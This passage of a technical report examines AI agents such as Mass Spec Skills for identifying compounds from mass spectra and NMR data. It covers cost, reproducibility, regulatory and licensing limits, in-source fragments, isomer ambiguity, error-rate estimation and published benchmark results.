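The agent therefore costs 27 to 35 times as much per spectrum. Asher and colleagues report that it costs about twenty times as much per correct identification, at $2.05 for the agent with MS-GPT against $0.10 for LSM-GEN alone. This gap is smaller because the agent is right more often.

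Nearly all of the agent's cost is for the language model's tokens, at list prices of $5 per million for input and $25 per million for output. Asher and colleagues call their totals an upper bound because they charged every input token at the full rate. The generators' only cost is for computing time. MS-GPT takes about 32 seconds per spectrum on a rented graphics processor, or 44 hours for all 5,000.

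The agent's value to a laboratory depends on the price of each additional correct structure. On Asher and colleagues' test set, the agent raised MS-GPT's accuracy from 33% to 56%, at a cost of about $4.80 per additional correct structure. Half the compounds in that set were well documented. If only 10% were, the agent's gain would shrink to about 11 percentage points, and each additional correct structure would cost about $10.

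The agent is still cheap compared with a chemist's time. If an hour of that time costs the laboratory $60, five minutes on one spectrum costs $5, several times the cost of the agent. But the agent saves money only if its answers reduce the time the chemist spends, and a wrong structure with a plausible explanation may take longer to reject than a plain list of candidates.

Asher and colleagues consider their agent too expensive to run on every spectrum in an untargeted study. They propose resolving most spectra by library matching and database retrieval, giving most of the rest to a generator alone, and using the agent only for the few that matter most. If library matching and retrieval resolve 2,000 of the 5,000 spectra, running MS-GPT on the other 3,000 costs $108, and running the agent on the 100 most important of these costs another $115. The total is $223 plus the small cost of the first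 searches, compared with $5,750 for running the agent on all 5,000.

The statistics that laboratories already use can pick out those important spectra. In Sartain and colleagues' study, the agent would have had to examine only eight compounds, at a cost of roughly $10. It is harder to tell whether the cheaper methods used before the agent have identified a compound correctly. A high-scoring match to the wrong isomer, for example, would keep a spectrum from reaching the agent. A laboratory could estimate how often this happens by sending the agent a random sample of the spectra that those methods appeared to identify.

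An agent like Mass Spec Skills could run the cheap stages itself. The cost of using the language model would hardly grow with the number of spectra if the agent wrote one script to search a library for matches to all 5,000 spectra, but would grow in proportion if it read and discussed each spectrum separately.

### Will the same request give the same answer twice?

A fixed program gives the same result if the input, version, settings and databases are the same. An agent given the same task again may choose a different tool or tolerance, because language models usually pick each token partly at random. In K-Dense's runs, for example, Sonnet without the skill passed the peptide task four times out of five, and likewise the adduct task, with an identical prompt each time. With the skill, it passed both tasks every time, but its five adduct results may still have differed, because the grading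 script accepted a wide range of signal counts.

In Google DeepMind's test, the models attempted each spectrum three times, so the results could show how consistent its agent is, but the press reports give only the average accuracy of 97%. That average corresponds to nine wrong answers in 300 attempts, which could be three spectra that the agent got wrong every time or nine that it got wrong once each. In the second case, about 450 of 5,000 similar spectra would get conflicting answers over three runs.

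Agents can also change the tools they use. The blog Heat Protein Lab (2026) describes using Google DeepMind's general science skills in Antigravity. A script for querying the Human Protein Atlas, a database of where the body makes each protein, failed, and the agent repaired it in the plugin's folder. The repair was useful, but the laboratory's copy then differed from everyone else's despite having the same version number.

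A saved script lets another chemist repeat part of an agent's analysis. If it calculated the formulas and matched the fragments, running it again requires no language model and should give the same numbers. Kohli and Matias promise "reproducible analysis scripts" from Antigravity, which would supplement the report from Mass Spec Skills. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) advertises auditable output from a rival product.

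But the script does not reproduce judgements the model made in its text, such as preferring one isomer because the sample came from a coffee plant. A chemist can assess that reason if the report includes it, but the model might weigh it differently in a second run. For a study with many samples, it is probably safest to develop the method with an agent, have a chemist check the script, and then run the same script unchanged on every sample.

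Asher and colleagues' set-up shows what a more complete record requires. They fixed the model by its identifier, started a new conversation for each spectrum, and saved every answer, reasoning trace and tool call. They also stored each tool result with the tool's version and inputs, so that a repeated call returned the same output. If a run ended in a technical error or an unreadable answer, they repeated it until they had a usable answer. A laboratory that does the same should record the failed attempts, since otherwise nobody can tell whether someone repeated a run because it crashed or because they disliked the answer.

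### Validated and regulated laboratories

Some laboratories must show in advance that a method works. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires them to document and validate changes to their software before using them. An agent that repairs a script during an analysis would break this rule. In the United States, companies that keep electronic records under Food and Drug Administration rules must validate their systems and keep time-stamped records of who created, changed or deleted what. A report that the agent writes at the end does not meet this record-keeping requirement, because it is the agent's own summary rather than an independent log.

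In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft annex to its rules for manufacturing medicines. The draft states that large language models should not be used in critical applications, and that a qualified person should check their output in less critical ones.

These rules allow agents in the research that comes before a validated test. An agent might propose that an unknown impurity in a drug is a particular breakdown product. The laboratory then buys or makes a standard of that compound, confirms the structure, and develops a fixed method to measure it. The validated method does not depend on how anyone first thought of the structure. Existing software is often used at the same stage. Agilent, for example, marks Sartain and colleagues' workflow for research use only, not for diagnostic procedures.

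### Data, licences and access

Antigravity runs on the chemist's computer, but Gemini runs on Google's servers, so the peaks and anything else the model reads leave the laboratory. Asher and colleagues' agent sent data to more places, since it reached the language model through Amazon's cloud and its tools through other remote services. The peaks alone may not reveal much, but a prompt that also names the disease, the drug programme and a suspected structure could reveal a company's unpublished work. According to 杨, companies can sign in to Antigravity through Google Cloud, but they would still have to check how the contract allows Google to store and use their data.

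Laboratories already send data to a server when they use GNPS or CSI:FingerID. Laboratories that can't share data may prefer programs that run entirely on their own computers, such as MetFrag with a local copy of a structure database.

Licences also limit what an agent can use. Academic researchers can use the SIRIUS web services for free, while companies need a licence from Bright Giant. If an agent searches a purchased copy of the NIST library on the chemist's computer and passes the matching spectra to a language model, it sends licensed data to a third party, which the library's terms may forbid. Passing on only the compound names and scores would reduce that risk, but then the model could not compare the peaks itself. An agent limited to public libraries may miss compounds that a laboratory's existing software would find. Sartain and colleagues, for example, identified many of the body's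 own metabolites in their samples with Agilent's commercial version of METLIN.

The agent makes these methods much easier to access for users without such libraries or programming skills. *Google, Antigravity용 Cheminformatics Skills 출시* notes that the skills in Google DeepMind's public repository are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification.

Google is also offering 10,000 scientists six months of Antigravity's highest usage tier for free. Applicants must pass an eligibility check, and Google is granting access in stages. The offer was already open when Google DeepMind released its drug design skills in early November, so mass spectrometry laboratories are competing for places with researchers from other sciences. A laboratory that gets a place could run the agent alongside its existing pipeline on samples whose contents it knows, and measure its own error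 rate and review time before it has to pay.

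## Identification tasks that remain undone

Mass Spec Skills takes the spectrum of one compound and proposes a structure. A laboratory also has work to do before and after that step, and the obstacles to that work vary. Sometimes the measurement did not record the necessary information, sometimes nobody has collected the reference data, and sometimes the software does not use information that is already in the data file.

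### From raw data to a list of compounds

Chi and colleagues processed 61 public datasets of human plasma and serum. The software typically found around 50,000 features in the datasets from Orbitrap instruments, a common high-resolution type. Only a quarter to a third of these features had a clean peak shape and stood well above the noise. Chi and colleagues counted a compound wherever features formed a recognisable family of ions. This gave 5,000 to 6,000 compounds per dataset, which accounted for about 16,000 features.

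Software finds such families by looking for features that leave the column together and differ by a known mass. For caffeine, features at m/z 195.0877 and 217.0696 differ by 21.9819, the mass difference between a sodium ion and a proton. A third feature at 196.0911 is 1.0034 higher than the first, which fits a caffeine molecule with one heavy carbon atom. The three features therefore belong to one compound with a neutral mass of 194.0804, and an agent needs to identify it only once.

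Faint compounds are hard to identify because their weaker peaks can fall below the detection limit. Caffeine's satellite peak is about a tenth as tall as its main peak, so it can't be detected if the main peak is less than about ten times the limit. If only the sodium adduct is visible, an analyst can't tell from the data whether the ion carries sodium or a proton. Chi and colleagues could group about 60% of the features in the most intense quarter into families, and a smaller share of the fainter ones.

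Laboratories that analyze the same sample get different feature tables. *MS1FA*, a paper on software for grouping ions, cites a comparison in which tables from different mass spectrometers overlapped by only 25%. El Abiead and colleagues attribute these differences mostly to instruments producing different adducts and fragments of the same molecules. Grouping the ions by molecule first would make the tables more comparable.

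A method called HERMES addresses the problem during the measurement by using formulas from structure databases to choose which ions to fragment, skipping background signals and redundant adducts. El Abiead and colleagues report that it gave three times as many confident identifications as a common way of choosing ions automatically. However, it may never fragment a compound whose formula is in no database.

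### How many unknowns are fragments from the ion source?

An in-source fragment can have exactly the same mass as an ion of another compound. Ornithine's proline-like fragment appears at m/z 116.0706, as protonated proline does. Retention time can distinguish them, because the fragment leaves the column with ornithine. An agent that receives only the peak list for 116.0706 could easily report proline and cite a good library match as evidence.

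Chemists can also test a suspected fragment by running the sample again with more energy in the source. El Abiead and colleagues show this for malate, at m/z 133.0142 in negative mode. A signal at m/z 115.0037 grows when they raise the energy from 0 to 5 or 10 electronvolts, so it is a fragment of malate.

Researchers still dispute how much of metabolomics' "dark matter" consists of in-source fragments. Martin Giera and Gary Siuzdak set off the dispute with a 2024 paper. In *The Dark Metabolome Debate Continues* (Strachan, 2025), they answer their critics that overlooking in-source fragmentation could undermine the credibility of metabolomics. In an interview published in July 2026, Siuzdak still said that in-source fragments account for roughly 70% of the peaks that METLIN's compounds produce at zero collision energy (LCGC International, 2026).

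In *Discovery of metabolites prevails amid in-source fragmentation*, El Abiead, Rutz and colleagues (2025) reprocessed public data on about 30,000 pure standards from another collection. The median number of fragments was between zero and two, depending on the adduct, and the median fragment was 1% as intense as its precursor. The critics add that neither the data nor the details of the method behind the 70% figure are available to check.

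A fragment with 1% of its precursor's signal is visible only if the precursor is at least a hundred times above the detection limit, which is common for a concentrated standard but not for most compounds in blood. Molecules with two or more hydroxyl groups are much more fragile, with a median of 16% for their strongest fragment. ATP, the cell's energy carrier, can also break down in the ion source into ADP and AMP, which are metabolites themselves. But El Abiead and colleagues clearly saw these fragments in only one of the three datasets they checked.

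To estimate the share in blood, Chi and colleagues first searched for common mass differences between ions that leave the column together. These differences could explain about 8% of the compounds in positive mode and 5% in negative mode. They then looked for known precursors accompanied by at least one of their known fragments, and found them for about 7% and 5%, respectively.

These shares are small, but 8% is still about 500 apparent compounds per dataset. An agent that treated each as a separate molecule would produce hundreds of wrong structures.

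This obstacle is mainly a software problem, because the raw data already contain the retention times and peak shapes needed to recognise most in-source fragments. A library search can also sometimes recognise one directly, since about 58% of the MS/MS records in the 2023 NIST library come from such fragments, according to El Abiead and colleagues. They know of no published biological conclusion that in-source fragments have overturned, although one 2025 study found that the fragments had led to wrong annotations of sugar-bearing plant compounds.

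### When two compounds share a spectrum

The filter that selects precursor ions is much coarser than the analyser that measures them, and typically lets through ions within a window about one m/z unit wide. Suppose caffeine and ferulic acid leave the column together. Their precursors, at m/z 195.0877 and 195.0652, both pass the filter, and the instrument records one spectrum with the fragments of both. The peaks at 138.0662 and 110.0713 come from caffeine, while ferulic acid produces peaks at 177.0546, from a loss of water, and 145.0284, from a further loss of methanol.

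If caffeine and a second compound contribute equally to a spectrum, its cosine similarity to a perfect library spectrum of caffeine is only 0.71. Software can often detect the mixture, because no part of caffeine's formula fits the peaks at 177.0546 and 145.0284 within 5 ppm. If the compounds overlap only partly as they elute and the instrument fragments them several times, software can also match each fragment to the precursor whose intensity rises and falls with it.

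Neither approach works for isomers that leave the column at exactly the same time. A mixture of theophylline and paraxanthine gives the same fragments as either compound alone, in intermediate proportions, so its spectrum looks like that of one compound measured at a slightly different collision energy. Solving this requires changing the measurement, by using a column that separates the two compounds.

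### Leucine, isoleucine and mirror images

The amino acids leucine and isoleucine both have the formula C6H13NO2 and appear at m/z 132.1019. They differ only in where a methyl group branches off the carbon chain. In the collision chamber, both lose water and carbon monoxide, which together weigh 46.0055, leaving a fragment at 86.0964. Isoleucine's fragment then loses ammonia more readily, so its spectrum has a stronger peak at 69.0699.

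Suppose leucine gives intensities of 30, 100 and 2 at m/z 132, 86 and 69, and isoleucine gives 30, 100 and 15 (invented numbers). The cosine between the two spectra is 0.99. A chemist who has measured both standards at the same collision energy may be able to tell them apart by the small peak at m/z 69.0699. But in a library search, a modest difference in collision energy can change that peak's intensity by more than it differs between the two amino acids.

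Mirror-image molecules, such as L-leucine (the form in proteins) and D-leucine (made by some bacteria), are even harder to tell apart. Their atoms are connected in the same way by bonds of the same strength, so collisions with helium or nitrogen break them identically. Their spectra are the same at every collision energy, so no software can distinguish the two molecules from these spectra.

Isoleucine has four spatial arrangements, in two mirror-image pairs. An ordinary column can in principle separate forms that are not mirror images of each other, such as L-isoleucine and L-alloisoleucine. Leucine has two more forms, so the peak at 132.1019 could be any of six compounds from these two amino acids alone.

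| Measurement | Leucine or isoleucine? | L-leucine or D-leucine? |
|---|---|---|
| MS/MS | A small difference in peak heights | No difference |
| Retention time | Different on a suitable column | Different only on a chiral column, or after a reaction with a chiral reagent |
| Ion mobility | A slight difference in the size of the ions, which a good instrument may resolve | No difference in an ordinary gas |
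| NMR | Clearly different | Different only with a chiral solvent or reagent |
| Reference standard | Shows which values belong to which compound | The same, if the method separates the two forms |

Ion mobility measures how fast ions drift through a gas, where compact ions travel faster than bulky ones. *Illuminating the Dark Multi-Omes* (Patti, 2025) presents it as a way to characterise molecules that conventional techniques leave unidentified. It can also separate some isomers before fragmentation, which helps keep their fragments from mixing in one spectrum.

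A chiral ("handed") column contains a material of one handedness, which holds one mirror-image form of a molecule longer than the other. For amino acids, El Abiead and colleagues mention Marfey's analysis, in which chemists attach a chiral reagent to the molecule. The products of L- and D-leucine are not mirror images of each other, so an ordinary column can separate them.

To tell whether an unknown is leucine or isoleucine, the chemist has to run reference standards of both and show that the method separates them. A leucine standard alone is not enough, because if the two compounds leave the column at the same time, the unknown will match that standard whichever one it is.

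Google DeepMind's concession about mirror-image molecules also applies to some isomers with very similar structures. 杨 and EconoTimes report that chemists need further measurements for both, such as retention time, ion mobility or NMR. That advice is right for leucine and isoleucine, but the ordinary forms of these three measurements cannot separate the mirror-image molecules L-leucine and D-leucine.

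### Which of the answers are wrong?

A laboratory that receives 1,000 proposed structures needs to know how many are wrong, and preferably which ones. The false discovery rate is the share of wrong answers among those the laboratory accepts. Protein researchers usually estimate it by adding decoys, which are false entries, to the database and having the software search real entries and decoys together. Every match to a decoy must be wrong, so researchers can count the decoy matches that pass the acceptance threshold to estimate how often wrong answers pass it.

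Suppose the database contains as many decoys as real entries, and the search accepts 400 real entries and 20 decoys. If a wrong answer is equally likely to be a real entry or a decoy, about 20 of the 400 accepted real entries are wrong, so the false discovery rate is about 5%.

Protein chemists can make decoys by reversing a protein's sequence, which produces a realistic chain that almost certainly does not exist. There is no equally simple method for small molecules. If the decoys look less plausible than real molecules, the software rejects them too easily and the estimated error rate is too low. Decoys also rarely imitate close isomers, as in Keys and Gentry's test.

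*rMSIfragment*, a paper on identifying lipids and their in-source fragments in tissue images, uses real compounds as decoys instead. They include substances foreign to the body and compounds that the researchers did not expect in their samples, which came from human moles. These decoys are chemically realistic, but skin can contain foreign substances such as sunscreen. A correct match to one of them would count as an error and make the estimated error rate too high.

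COSMIC, from the group behind SIRIUS, assigns a confidence score from 0 to 1 to CSI:FingerID's top candidate for each spectrum. A classifier trained on spectra of known compounds computes this confidence from features such as the candidate's CSI:FingerID score, its lead over the second candidate, and how unusual such a score would be for a wrong candidate. Chemists can then sort all the annotations in a dataset by confidence and start with the most reliable. To convert a confidence score into an error rate, they still need known compounds similar to those in their samples.

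*Unlocking Potentially Therapeutic Phytochemicals in Capadulla (Doliocarpus dentatus) from Guyana*, a study of a medicinal plant, is an example of how laboratories use such scores. The researchers considered the COSMIC score together with the score from ZODIAC, another part of SIRIUS. They made no tentative identification if the ZODIAC score was below 50%, and for screening they required more than 90% from SIRIUS and more than 70% from ZODIAC. These percentages apply to the molecular formula, so a wrong isomer can easily pass. They therefore also compared the fragments with each proposed structure by hand.

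An agent could give a calibrated probability with every answer, so that, for example, about 180 of 200 structures given a probability of 90% would be right. Press reports on Mass Spec Skills describe an auditable report for each spectrum but don't mention a probability that the structure is wrong. MSAgent states its confidence, which correlates moderately with its results, but even a perfect correlation would not show calibration, because an agent could rank its answers perfectly and still be far too confident. It might, for example, assign 60%, 70% and 80% to answers that are right 20%, 30% and 40% of the time.

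Google DeepMind's test produced about nine wrong answers per model, too few to check whether stated probabilities match actual error rates. The main obstacle is a lack of data. Developers need many spectra with known answers, including difficult spectra and spectra of compounds that are in no database.

### Samples unlike the test set

Calibration on one kind of sample may not carry over to another. Google DeepMind tested made-to-order synthetic compounds, and the press reports give no separate results for natural products, lipids or GC-MS data.

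*Plant single-cell metabolomics and metabolite imaging* estimates that roughly 2% to 15% of features in plants match known metabolites. Compounds in single plant cells are especially difficult to identify because each cell contains so little of them. Google DeepMind's 97% may not apply to such faint signals, because its test left out spectra with few useful fragments.

Some natural products are also hard to identify because they contain unexpected elements. Few known natural products contain fluorine, for example, although it is common in drugs. The developers of DreaMS told The Analytical Scientist that they are using their model to look for fluorinated compounds in plants and have already confirmed new structures by NMR. Excluding fluorine from a formula search would usually be sensible for plant samples, but the search could not then find these compounds.

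Mass spectra often identify lipids only partially. *Proposal for a common nomenclature for fragment ions in mass spectra* distinguishes two levels of detail. The exact mass of a lipid with two fatty acid chains may show that the chains have 34 carbon atoms and one double bond in total. The lipid's fragments may then show that one chain has 16 carbons and the other has 18 and the double bond, but they usually do not show where on the chain the double bond is.

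A structure database lists each position of a lipid's double bond as a separate molecule, so an agent that has to return one exact structure must guess among those that fit the evidence. It may be marked wrong even though it used all the evidence correctly. For many lipids, the right answer is the whole group of structures that fit. Missing reference data is not the main obstacle here, since the nomenclature paper's online calculator has fragment data for more than 430,000 lipids.

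GC-MS, which separates compounds as gases, needs a partly different method. Its most common ion source bombards molecules with electrons, which breaks many of them immediately and often leaves no intact ion. Without the mass of the intact molecule, an agent can't start by working out the formula and collecting the candidates that fit it. It could still search the good libraries that exist for these spectra, but a result for MS/MS spectra does not show how well it would do.

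More than 40% of the metabolomics data in public repositories has no MS/MS spectra, according to El Abiead and colleagues. Software can use in-source fragments instead, collecting ions that elute together into an artificial spectrum and searching a library with it. But these fragments form at low energy, so there are fewer informative ones, and ions from other adducts get mixed in. The resulting identifications are less certain than those from a real MS/MS spectrum.

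### Choosing the next measurement

When a spectrum leaves several candidates, a chemist has to decide whether another measurement is worth making and, if so, which one. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From MS/MS evidence to adaptive spectroscopic characterization*, trained a neural network to make this decision. The network starts with an MS/MS spectrum and a ranked list of up to 128 similar candidates. It can then request an infrared spectrum, either of two kinds of NMR spectrum, or an MS/MS spectrum of ions with the opposite charge, or it can stop.

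The training balances accuracy against effort by minimising a loss:

loss = 1 − 1 / (rank of the right structure) + 0.25 × (number of extra measurements)

If the right structure is ranked second, stopping incurs a penalty of 0.5, while a measurement that moves it to first place reduces the total penalty to 0.25. If the right structure is already first, the same measurement adds 0.25 without improving the ranking. When the right structure could be either first or second, the network should therefore request the measurement only if second place is more likely.

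Starting from positive-ion spectra, the network raised the share of compounds whose correct structure ranked first from 80.1% to 93.8%, using about 230 extra measurements per 1,000 compounds. Making all four extra measurements for every compound would take 4,000 and raise the share to 97.7%. A simpler rule, which took measurements in a fixed order and stopped at a threshold, reached 89.3% with about 180.

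The network also accounts for chemical differences between the candidates. In one case, the top candidate had four nitrile groups (a carbon triple-bonded to a nitrogen) and no carbonyl group, while the correct structure, ranked second, had one carbonyl and no nitriles. The network selected carbon NMR as the next measurement, and the spectrum contained a peak typical of a carbonyl group. The correct structure then moved to first place, and the previous top candidate fell to 23rd.

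Gao and colleagues note that any of the four measurements would have ranked the right structure first in this case. A real laboratory would then have reason to prefer the MS/MS spectrum of the opposite charge, which needs only another run of the same sample. NMR needs a purified compound, usually at least a microgram, which is about a trillion times the attograms that mass spectrometry can detect under the right conditions. Gao and colleagues gave all four measurements the same cost, and nearly all of the network's first requests were for NMR. Realistic costs would probably change those requests.

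The approach is promising, but all the spectra were simulated and the right structure was always on the list, so its accuracy on real samples is unknown. If the learned estimate of how much ranking error would remain after stopping proves to be calibrated on measured spectra, it will be close to what chemists need from an agent.

### Agents that interpret NMR spectra

An agent that recommends NMR is more useful if it can also interpret the result. In a proton NMR spectrum, hydrogen atoms in different surroundings give peaks at different positions. The area of a peak shows how many hydrogens it represents, and its splitting shows how many hydrogens are on neighbouring atoms. Carbon NMR gives a separate peak for each kind of carbon.

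*NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem* (Espejo Morales, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on molecular formulas and lists of peaks from raw proton and carbon NMR files. The agent had tools for processing the peaks and checking proposed structures, but could not browse the web or write code. It first listed the groups of atoms the peaks suggested, then assembled them into whole molecules. The table gives the share of molecules its first choice got right, and the results for coding agents that had Python but none of these tools.

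| System | Teaching set (236 molecules) | Alberts set (15 molecules) | AstraZeneca set (34 molecules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMR tools with Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 71.1% | 20.6% |
| NMR tools with GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | 66.7% | 7.8% |
| NMR tools with Qwen3.5 | 55.0% | 35.6% | 2.0% |
| Python only, GPT-5.5 | 62.3% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| Python only, Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.6% | 24.4% | 6.9% |
| Graduate students | – | 66.7% | – |

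The best agent did about as well as the graduate students, leading by 4.4 percentage points, or less than one molecule out of 15. On the AstraZeneca set, which contains larger, drug-like molecules and spectra with impurities, the agent was wrong about four times out of five. Unknowns from real samples are likely to be closer to this set than to the teaching set's clean spectra of small molecules. On the teaching set, a neural network trained on measured spectra did better than the agent, scoring 96.2%.

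The choice of language model mattered much more here than in Google DeepMind's test. With the same NMR tools, accuracy on the Alberts set ranged from 35.6% to 71.1% depending on the model. This is probably because the tools process data and check structures but do not propose any, so the language model has to come up with the right molecule itself. In Google DeepMind's test, the agent could get candidates from PubChem.

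Results also vary with the problems and the setup. In a study Anthropic published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 solved fifteen NMR problems. The same model, with only Python, identified about a quarter of the Alberts molecules.

The agent can reject impossible structures by checking whether a proposal has the right formula and a consistent number of rings and multiple bonds, whether the peaks account for all the hydrogens, and whether the number of distinct hydrogens and carbons agrees with the spectra. Espejo Morales and colleagues emphasise that a structure can pass these checks and fit the data but still be wrong.

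The last check can even misidentify leucine as isoleucine. The two have the same formula, so only this check could separate them. It predicts the number of distinct carbons from the symmetry of the bonds, which gives six for isoleucine but five for leucine, because two of leucine's methyl groups look equivalent. But leucine is chiral, which puts those two methyl groups in slightly different surroundings, so its measured spectrum normally has six carbon peaks. For a leucine sample, a strict comparison of the counts would therefore reject leucine and accept isoleucine. An agent would have to look at the peak positions, or compare the spectrum with that of a leucine standard, to get the right answer.
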